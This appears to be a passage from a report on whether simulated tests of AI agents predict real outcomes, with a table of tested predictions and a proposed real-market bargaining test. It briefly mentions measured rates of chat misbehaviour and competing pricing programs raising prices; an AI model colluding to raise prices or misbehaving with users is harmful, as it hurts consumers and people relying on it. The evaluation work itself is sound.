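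Successful forecasts can also lead people to stop collecting the evidence needed to check them. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a company that normally tries each change on a random share of its users before adopting it. If the company starts to rely on simulated tests instead, it no longer learns how the changes it adopted would have done in such a trial, so the tests could stop predicting anything without anyone noticing. The paper proposes that the company keep running real trials on a random sample of the changes that the tests approved. GPT-5.5 overlooked a similar gap in the evidence in the Stockholm café, when it concluded that the opening hours were ideal because the café had no sales while it was closed.

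### Which predictions researchers have tested

The table lists what each kind of evidence has compared, and whether anyone wrote down the prediction first.

| Prediction | Compared with | Fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in economic games predicts a team's work | Another simulation | No |
| One agent's choices predict those of a team | Another simulation | No |
| Stronger models get better prices | Unexecuted trades in real goods | No |
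| Success in a simulated shop predicts success in a real one | A few real shops, under different conditions | No |
| Competing pricing programs raise prices | Margins at petrol stations | No |
| Rates of misbehaviour in chat | Real conversations after release | Yes, for GPT-5.4 |

The only forecasts that researchers fixed in advance and then checked against real use concern how a model replies to a person, not how agents cooperate or bargain with one another. Those forecasts came from replayed conversations, which are about as unrestricted as a simulation can be. For the small games that most of this report describes, researchers have only tested whether results carry over to a second simulation.

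A market like Project Deal could provide the missing test. Before trading began, researchers could have each model play a bargaining game with binding offers, then publish a forecast of which model would get better prices and by how much. They would have to carry out the trades in the mixed markets as well, so some people would lose money because they were assigned the weaker agent. At a few dollars an item, a company could afford to compensate them.
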